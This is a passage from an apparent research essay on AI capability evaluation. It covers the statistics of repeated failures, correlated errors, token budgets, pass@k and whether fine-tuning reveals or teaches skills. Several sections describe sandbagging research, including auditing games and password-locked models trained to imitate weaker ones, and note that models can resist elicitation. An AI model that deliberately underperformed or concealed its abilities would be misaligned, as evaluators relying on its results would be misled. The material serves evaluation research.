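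Often she doesn't know q and wants to learn how low the success rate might be. Suppose a model fails 100 independent tries. If its true success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the general formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. With n tries and α equal to one minus the confidence level, the limit is

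1 − α^(1/n).

If a model fails all 100 tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 2.95%. A model with that success rate has a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 tries. A model that has failed 100 times in a row could therefore still be likely to succeed for someone who tries 100 more times.

That is close to a worst case, though, and treating it as the best estimate would be a mistake. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe how this mistake could have misled Smith, whose newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but only 1.8%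 using the upper limit, so the upper limit, which might seem cautious, understated the danger.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that when an event has not occurred in any trial, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, even among priors that statisticians regard as neutral. Their warning applies to the 100 failed tries. If the evaluator starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 tries is about 50%. If she uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, the chance is about 29%.

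Neither prior gives any weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so she can't conclude from either that success is impossible. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses a method with the same limitation. The method predicts success over many attempts from a few by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across problems. It assumes that each problem has a fixed success rate above 0 and that attempts are independent. This is a sensible way to estimate how fast successes will accumulate, but the assumptions imply, whatever the data, that every problem will eventually be solved.

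An evaluator can learn more from a failed attempt by looking at how close it came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a given prompt would produce a harmful output, such as a specific sentence on how to make chlorine gas. Many prompts that seemed not to work had a small but nonzero probability of doing so. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities from a test of 100 to 1,000 prompts and extrapolated to the highest they would expect among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. This method helps with rare outputs from prompts like those in the test, but not with a kind of prompt that nobody has thought of.

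The strength of evidence from repeated failures also depends on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test in which two early Gemini models had to complete a four-stage task. Evaluators started each model ten times at the beginning of every stage, and it failed all forty times. If the stages are no easier in real use than in the test, forty failures give 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task, but only within a limited number of attempts at single stages. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, and 10 if the agent keeps the stages it has passed.

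### Failures with a common cause

The calculations so far assume that tries are independent, but repeated failures often have the same cause. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that something in her setup, perhaps a filter or an unsuitable answer format, makes even an able model fail every time. Otherwise, an able model passes 90% of the time. The chance that an able model fails n times in a row is then

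0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1ⁿ.

This never falls below 0.5, however large n gets. With a prior of 0.3, the first failure lowers the probability of ability to 0.191, the second lowers it to 0.178, and a hundred more would not lower it below 0.176. If the evaluator instead checks the filter and the format and finds nothing wrong, the first failure alone lowers it to 0.041.

In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) report that further training cut a language model's score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half, to 25.14. Because of a mistake in the training code, the model was no longer learning when to stop, so it often gave the right answer and then spoiled its response by continuing to write. When the researchers corrected the mistake and repeated the training on the same data, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the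 extra training. An evaluator who had counted the failures as independent evidence of poor reasoning would have become very confident in a false conclusion.

How much repeats are worth depends on how strongly their results are correlated. If n repeats have an average correlation ρ, a common approximation treats them as equivalent to

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured this for language models that judged the same items ten times each. Correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even for the least correlated model, doubling the number to twenty only raised their worth from 1.81 to 1.89. These were repeats of identical questions, so they are close to the worst case.

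Different questions written from the same template are also correlated, though usually less so. Kaur gives the example of prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which makes 100 prompts worth about 29 independent ones. Using 29 as a rough guide raises the upper limit after 100 failures from 2.95% to about 10%. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on its last reply, has run one trial. To run a second, the evaluator has to start again with a different expert or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

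Common causes can also make successes occur together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues imagine a two-stage task in which every attempt succeeds if some hidden condition holds and fails otherwise. If the condition holds in one run out of ten, an evaluator who tests the stages separately will find a 10% success rate for each and, assuming independence, will expect an agent to pass both in two attempts 1% of the time, although the true rate is 10%.

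### Estimating q

In some fields, researchers know roughly how often their tests miss what they are looking for. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020), in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, looked for a fungus that kills salamanders and found it in none of 11,189 samples, nearly all from the United States. They assumed that a swab detects the fungus on 75% of infected animals and that 10% of the animals at an infected site carry it. Testing 30 animals then gives a 90% chance of finding it:

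1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.10)³⁰ ≈ 0.90.

This is the q for one site. They concluded that the fungus was very unlikely to be at the sites they had sampled, unless it was widespread but rare within each population. In that case q would have been much lower, and the failure to detect the fungus would have been weaker evidence that it was absent.

An evaluator can estimate q for a language model with control tasks. These are questions the model is known to be able to answer, matched to the real test in format, length and difficulty, and run in the same setup. If the model passes 90 out of 100, then 0.9 is a reasonable estimate of q, provided that anything that could hide the model's ability on the real test would also affect the controls. This condition is easy to violate. For example, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology questions from reaching the model, but controls on ordinary history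 would still have given a high estimate of q.

The other approach is to keep the questions and change the model. Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the ability, which she compares to a positive control in a lab experiment. She says that AI labs routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test brings out their ability, and that nobody can weigh a negative result without that rate. The number of runs also matters. If a reference model passes nine of ten runs, the estimate of q is 0.9, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is only about 0.61. If the prior probability that the model under test has the ability is 0.3, one failure lowers it to 0.041 using the estimate, or 0.145 using the lower limit.

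A reference model can mislead if it cooperates and the model under test does not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) deals with this by testing models that have a known ability but hide it. One team of researchers fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Changing the prompt did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, so q was low for that method. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought it out, so q was close to 1. The high figure applies to models that researchers had trained to sandbag, and fine-tuning might work less well on a model that had learned to sandbag in some other way.

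The same fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of models that hadn't been sandbagging, so an evaluator who treated every improvement as proof of sandbagging would have been wrong about those models. *What Lies Beyond Perception* recommends including a model that is known to be weak and not sandbagging, so that evaluators can check whether their method detects concealment or just weakness.

### Inferring ability from patterns across tasks

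A single failure usually has more than one possible explanation. Suppose a chemistry test requires a model both to know some chemistry and to write its answer in an awkward format. The evaluator thinks that the model will pass if it can do both, and that it has a 70% chance of being able to do each, independently of the other. If it fails, the probability that it doesn't know the chemistry rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. If it then answers an easy question in the same format, she can rule out the format, which leaves only the explanation that it doesn't know the chemistry.

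Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, apply this reasoning to many abilities and tasks at once. They studied agents that look for rewards in a simulated space. Some tasks test object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when out of sight. An agent might have to remember which of three walls a reward went behind and then find its way there. If it fails, it may lack object permanence, have a poor memory or navigate badly. Control tasks with nothing hidden help to separate these explanations.

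The researchers draw a diagram, called a measurement layout, of how they expect each ability to affect performance. As in ADeLe, the chance of coping with each demand depends on the agent's level of the matching ability. Where a task needs several abilities, the layout multiplies the chances together, so that excellent navigation can't make up for being unable to see the reward. A computer program then estimates the ability levels that would best explain all of an agent's passes and failures. It also estimates biases, such as a preference for turning left, and how much of the behaviour is noise.

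To test this, the team split into two groups. One invented 30 agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results, and the other tried to infer each agent's abilities from them. The second group's descriptions were right for about 75% of the agents. This group did especially well with agents that had object permanence but failed because of one specific weakness, which a simple reading of the score would get wrong. It couldn't detect agents that faked object permanence with a trick, such as going to the last place they saw the reward.

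One agent was built to understand hidden objects in tasks with cups, but to pass only 10% of the other tasks. The layout had no term for the type of task, so the program wrongly counted the other failures as evidence that the agent lacked object permanence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents, but 0.13 for the 13 whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout. A layout for hazardous chemistry that left out refusals would count them as ignorance, as an ADeLe profile can. Adding a term for refusals would help only if the model also answered some comparable questions.

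## Can a failure disappear when the test setup changes?

An evaluator can find out whether the setup caused a failure by changing the setup and rerunning the test with the same weights. If the model now passes, its weights were already good enough for success, at least with the new setup's help. That help may be small, such as extra room to write an answer but no hints, or large, such as a prompt containing half the solution.

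### Running out of room

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may produce. If a model reaches the cap before answering, most benchmarks score the missing answer as a wrong one. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, recorded the two outcomes separately. They gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models 150 mathematics problems and 150 multiple-choice science questions. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the Qwen models reached the cap before answering in 49 of 450 mathematics attempts, and the DeepSeek models in 5 of 300. No model did so on the science questions. Someone who knew how much each model tends to write could have predicted many of these failures without knowing whether the model could do the mathematics.

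When Yang and Hou raised the cap to 8,192 tokens for the DeepSeek models, all five unfinished attempts reached an answer. Three were right and two were wrong, so the lower cap had hidden some successes and some ordinary mistakes. They didn't repeat the Qwen mathematics test with the higher cap, so it is unclear how many of those 49 attempts would have succeeded.

Some failures disappear without any change to the model's output. A grading program may reject a correct answer, for example because it doesn't recognise that two expressions are equal. Yang and Hou had three language models judge 164 mathematics answers that their grading program had not marked correct. The judges unanimously accepted 118 and unanimously rejected 21. At the lower cap, the DeepSeek models trailed the Qwen models by 7.9 percentage points before this audit and led by 6.9 after it. But the audit covered 93% of DeepSeek's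 apparent failures and only 31% of Qwen's, so the reversal doesn't show which models are better at mathematics.

### Reasoning before answering

In 2022, researchers at Google popularised chain-of-thought prompting, which uses worked examples to get a model to write out its steps before answering. It raised the score of PaLM, then Google's largest language model, from about 18% to 57% on grade-school math word problems. A forecast based on the old prompts would have correctly predicted the results with those prompts but greatly underestimated what the model could do. Users can now turn reasoning on or off in some reasoning models.

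In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used two sets of factual questions, most of which required a single fact and no working out. The models had no web search, so any fact they recalled had to come from their weights. The researchers measured how often at least one of up to 100 answers to a question was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

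In one experiment to find the reason, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy on single answers from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less, which suggests that the extra tokens let the model do more computation before it answered.

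In another experiment, researchers took the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. When they put the remaining facts in the prompt and turned reasoning off, the model regained most of the improvement it had shown with reasoning on. The model had produced those facts itself, so it apparently needed to recall related material before it could retrieve the answer.

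On one set of questions, results improved with up to 2,048 tokens of filler, then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. When the model wrote real reasoning instead of filler, its answers were more likely to be false if the reasoning included made-up facts.

### Allowing more attempts

Sampling is random, so a model may pass on the second or the hundredth attempt with no other change to the setup. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for a task, they collect n attempts, count the c successes and calculate

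pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen attempts are failures. If a model succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is about 19% and pass@50 is about 75%.

According to *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a model's consistent failure across a vast number of samples suggests that the problem is beyond its reasoning ability. That is reasonable if nothing else in the setup is holding the model back. This condition matters because, on the factual questions, models that failed 100 times with reasoning off sometimes succeeded with reasoning on.

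The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks more capable. Developers often train models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and the training reinforces correct ones. This usually improves the first attempt, but *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which the trained model solves fewer distinct problems than the original base model when both get many attempts. The paper attributes this to the trained model committing too strongly to one approach on problems that the base model solved only occasionally.

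In a made-up example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Training has raised its success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 10% to 60%. With 50 attempts per problem, however, the base model should solve 99.5% of the problems on average, while the trained model still solves 60%.

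The effect varies between models and tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) compared several base models with versions trained by standard RLVR. Training raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) in some cases and lowered it in others, and the average was slightly below that of the base models. *INFUSER* (2026), which tests another training method, found that the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on four mathematics benchmarks at every number of attempts up to 128. On a general reasoning benchmark, the base model caught up at four attempts.

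An evaluator who tests a trained model once may underestimate what the base model could do with more attempts. This matters most when the developer has released the base model's weights.

### When is a success just luck?

With enough attempts, a model can pass a test by guessing. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in ten tries. *INFUSER* leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

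Lucky guesses are less likely on questions without listed options, but they still happen. Every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random from this range would have about a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000. A language model could do better by guessing only plausible numbers, even if it couldn't solve the problem.

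*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that with a very large number of attempts (k), flawed reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer by chance, and it recommends between 2 and 32 attempts. That range is sensible for comparing models at mathematics, but it would probably miss a model that writes a working cyberattack once in a thousand tries.

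An evaluator can better judge a rare success by asking how often guessing would succeed. If a model answers an AIME problem correctly once in 5,000 attempts, it has done worse than random guessing, which would succeed about five times. Random guessing would almost never produce hundreds of lines of working attack code, so one success in 5,000 attempts at that task deserves attention. The evaluator should still read the transcript, in case the model copied the solution or exploited a fault in the test. She can also change the details of the task and see whether the model succeeds again.

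Searching for a good prompt also makes a high score by luck more likely. A model that guesses on a test of ten four-option questions has only a 2% chance of getting six or more right. If an evaluator tries 100 prompts and the guesses are independent each time, there is an 86% chance that at least one prompt will produce such a score. To avoid being misled, the evaluator should choose the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its success rate on another.

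### Larger computing budgets

Agents that use tools can work on a task for hours, so their results depend heavily on how much computation the evaluator allows. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this computation with a token budget, which caps the total amount of text a model can read and write during a run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short cybersecurity challenges were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Some needed as many as 50 million.

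The table shows several of AISI's comparisons. A time horizon here is the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity time horizon of one recent model | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Cybersecurity time horizon at the frontier | 2.5 million | 50 million | About 2 hours to 14 hours |
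| Performance on two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million | 10 million | Up about 25% |
| Progress through two simulated cyberattacks | 10 million | 100 million | Up by as much as 59% |

One of the simulated attacks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who capped every run at 10 million would have seen only failures, however many runs she did.

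AISI found that agents need more computation for tasks that take people longer. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The evidence comes only from cybersecurity and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot.

A team led by AISI researchers tested the effect more systematically. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same tests in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They also drew on AISI's earlier cybersecurity results. Their main setup had three features:

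- Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, which is 10 to 1,000 times more than these benchmarks usually allow.
- When the text of a run grew too long for the model to handle, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier part.
- The model could submit up to 999 answers, although the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one.

Larger budgets substantially improved performance on several of the benchmarks, including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark.

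In half of the runs, the program reported whether each answer was correct and ended the run at the first fully correct one. This helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. With this feedback, a model can succeed without recognising that its answer is right. Whether that is a fair test depends on the intended use. Someone attacking a computer can see whether the attack worked, but someone asking for a diagnosis usually can't check each suggestion straight away. In the other runs, the program confirmed only that it had saved the answer, so these runs better show what the model can do without outside checking.

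Newer models generally make better use of large token budgets. In an earlier set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that recent models kept improving as the budget grew, while older ones gained less. Frontier cybersecurity time horizons have grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

It can be hard to tell when a budget is large enough. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated attacks, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. It completed one attack but got stuck in the other. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) became the first to complete both. Because the two checkpoints have different weights, this success doesn't show that the earlier one would have completed both attacks with a larger budget.

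AISI now looks for the smallest budget at which a further increase no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such a plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, so the evaluator needs to check what stopped each run before treating the plateau as a limit on the model's ability.

### When a better setup changes little

Improvements to the setup sometimes make little difference. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the performance of every model in AISI's comparison levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and least where feedback is weak or absent. When Yang and Hou quadrupled the DeepSeek models' output cap, overall accuracy in mathematics rose by only 1.3 percentage points, well within the margin of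 error. Most of the models' answers already fit within the lower cap.

Changing the code around a model can also have little effect. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, usually runs models in its own fairly simple harnesses. In one, the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Another adds an adviser that the agent consults before each action. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these with two specialised coding harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have a longer time horizon in Claude Code, nor did GPT-5 in Codex.

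This result makes it less likely that METR's simple harnesses had badly understated those two models. METR compared its own working setup with two other good ones, so the result doesn't show that harnesses are unimportant. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that in older METR work on agents, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions.

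If an evaluator tries several improvements to the test setup, each aimed at a different obstacle, and none of them helps, the evaluator has better reason to think that a model with the ability would have passed.

### Supplying the missing step

An evaluator can also do part of the task for the model, which can show which part caused the failure. For example, to add up the dice in a photograph, a model has to read each die correctly and then add the numbers. If it gives the wrong total, the evaluator can tell it what each die shows and ask again. A correct total would suggest that the model can add but misread the picture.

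In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) apply this method to models that process images and video as well as text. They divided 10 complex tasks into 46 smaller ones and drew a diagram for each task showing which steps depended on which. They then tested 12 models in three ways: with no help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with incorrect answers to those steps. The table gives the average accuracy by type of step.

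| Type of step | No help | Correct earlier steps | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | About half |
| Spatial reasoning | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal reasoning | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive tasks | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models did worst on the cognitive tasks, which involve higher-level reasoning. When given the correct earlier steps, they did better on these tasks than on spatial or temporal reasoning. More than half of the apparent reasoning failures therefore came from mistakes made earlier in the task. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remained even with help, so a lack of skill is a more likely explanation for those.

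The step a model does worst on is not always the one that causes it to fail the whole task. In one six-step task, a model scored lowest on the fifth step when each was tested separately, but giving it the correct answer to the second step alone raised its accuracy on the whole task from 27% to 65%. Across the benchmark, supplying the answer to the single most useful step achieved 84% of the improvement from supplying every answer. An evaluator who looked only at the separate scores would often have chosen the wrong step to fix.

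In the cognitive tasks, 10 of the 12 models did better with *incorrect* earlier steps than with no help, so the improvement from correct steps doesn't come entirely from the information they contain. Even a wrong answer may show the model how to break up the problem.

Success with these hints shows that the model can do the rest of the task when someone else has done part of it, not that it could have completed the whole task by itself. This may still matter for a dangerous task, because if a model fails only at a step that most users could do themselves, its failure on the whole task is weak evidence of how much it could help them.

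### Right once, but not every time

A model that sometimes succeeds may still lack the ability as defined here, because the definition requires *reliable* success. Models can fall short of that even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. They built each group from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

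The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For every group of questions, they got a right answer at least once in four. But when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and related versions, they averaged only 85.8%. Some of the weaker models were much less consistent, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time.

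Occasional slips can account for a drop of the size seen in the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time on each question, with independent errors, has about an 89% chance of giving four right answers in a row. It would also make about 16 mistakes in 544 questions. An evaluator could be almost certain that this model would get at least one question wrong, but it would answer most of the missed questions correctly if she asked again. Her prediction would be accurate even though the model was able to answer every question.

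Some of the errors were of a different kind. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

### Results without their setups

A reader can judge whether a failure might disappear in another setup only if the paper describes the original setup. Gringras and Salahshoor found that most papers leave out much of this information. They used a language model to identify 18,574 papers published since 2022 that tested language models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education, then examined the full text of 4,766 of them.

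Of the papers that tested models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Of those that tested models able to use tools, 5.6% stated whether the researchers allowed tool use. More papers, 71.9%, reported on prompting. Only 1.18% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model, and 18.4% gave the date of the test.

Many papers also generalize far beyond the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their findings about "AI" or language models in general. They give the hypothetical example of a paper that tests GPT-4o mini with no reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who read only the abstract could not tell that the paper had tested a small, older model in a very basic setup.

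The models in these papers were often out of date as well. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the typical paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the strongest one available at the time. Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet by less than that, roughly three quarters as much. The 10.45-point figure depends on guesses about when researchers ran their tests. In the 746 papers that stated the test date and used a model on the index, the gap was 3.52 points.

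Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how much a poor setup could matter. They start with a score of 80.8% on a software engineering benchmark and apply nine downgrades, which reduce it to an estimated 9.9%. This is weak evidence about setups, because the three steps based on direct measurements also involved switching to an older model, and the other six are estimates. They also didn't rerun any of the papers' tests, so they can't say how many of the reported failures would have disappeared with a better model or setup. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but they found no reliable difference.

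## If a model succeeds only after more training, was it able before?

A better prompt or a larger budget leaves a model's weights unchanged, so any success belongs to the same model that failed earlier. But some models never attempt the task in any setup an evaluator tries. She can fine-tune such a model on a few worked answers until it starts making attempts, then see how good they are. This tests whether the model would succeed if it tried, a condition central to many accounts of ability.

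To credit a model with an ability it showed only after more training, an evaluator needs a reason to think that the training revealed the skill and didn't teach it. If the chemistry model that refuses every question answers correctly after training on ten examples, it is natural to conclude that it already knew the chemistry. With enough examples, though, the weak chemistry model might pass too, and so might a network that started out as random numbers, because models also acquire skills through training. Strictly speaking, the model that succeeds after fine-tuning is a different model, because its weights have changed.

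### Hiding an ability on purpose

Researchers can measure how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities by trying it on models they know have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Researchers can use the password to measure the hidden ability, then check how much of it fine-tuning recovers without the password.

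The team locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining the fault in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. On the first three, which call for long answers, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a page of code.

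The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the locked models overtook Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many answers they saw. On the task of explaining faults, training on correct reference explanations still left a large gap, but training on explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed most of it. An evaluator who trains a model on poor or unsuitable demonstrations may therefore recover only part of an ability and mistake it for the whole.

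The team used reinforcement learning to test the case where nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can check whether an answer is right. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining faults. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at the subject, and produced so few correct solutions that the training had little to reinforce. Reinforcement learning failed when the locked model had learned to output random tokens.

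Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give a formula that helps to explain this. Many forms of reinforcement learning reward good answers while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of an answer y to

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would become right about 96% of the time, but one that was right once in a billion would still be right only about once in 45,000. Real training would probably do even less for the second model, because it has to sample a success before it can reinforce it.

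Greenblatt and colleagues had created all these locks by fine-tuning models that were already trained, which could have made the locks unusually shallow. To check, they also trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions to lists of digits. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had mostly trained the hidden skill to a high level before hiding it. A skill that a model learned incidentally, and was never trained to do well, might be harder to bring out.

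*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared fine-tuning with methods that don't change the model's weights. On multiple-choice questions, good prompting was enough to bring out abilities hidden behind a password. On a coding task, with models built to be harder to unlock, only fine-tuning worked. Models can also learn to resist training meant to bring out an ability, so unsuccessful fine-tuning doesn't show that a model lacked the ability.

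### Four ways to tell revealing from teaching

Evaluators have no password to unlock hidden abilities in an ordinary model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and that training can raise the score in either case. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to look at how the improvement came about.

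**How much data did it take?** A model that already has a skill should need only enough examples to see what the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues make this precise by measuring how surprised a model is by each correct answer. An answer to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a model guessing among four options pays 2 bits per answer. They add up what the model pays for each training example just before it learns from that example, then subtract what the finished model would pay for the same number of new ones:

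EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training answer, and L is the finished model's average loss on new questions. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much information useful for new questions the model learned from the training data.

Suppose two models start by guessing on four-option questions, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both reach a loss of 0.2 bits per answer by the end of 1,000 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.2 after only five examples, so its total loss is 5 × 2 + 995 × 0.2 = 209 bits. Subtracting 200 bits, the total for 1,000 answers at the final loss, leaves an EDL of 9 bits. The second model improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its total loss is about 1,100 bits and its EDL is about 900. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second had to absorb about 100 times as much information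 from the examples.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure in experiments on several families of models and finds that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a single example. According to Donoway and colleagues, each additional example contributes less than the one before when training reveals a skill, but the contribution per example can rise at first when training teaches a skill with several parts, because the model can't generalise until it has seen most of them.

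The best evidence that EDL tracks prior knowledge comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation. Training that had looked like teaching the model a new ability then began to look like revealing one it already had, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When researchers shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn, EDL fell to nearly zero.

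The measure depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. It also counts what the model learns about format, such as writing "The answer is X", so they recommend scoring only the answer itself.

If a model already has a skill, a tiny adjustment to its weights may be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning remains when researchers train only a few randomly chosen parameters in models that have billions. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

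In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which shifted the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along directions fixed in advance. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store about 26 letters of plain text. That is too little to encode a course in arithmetic, so the model must have had most of the skill already.

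Some of that gain may have come from the test setup, since the same paper also cites another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model. The improvement on harder problems is more convincing. Training just 13 parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

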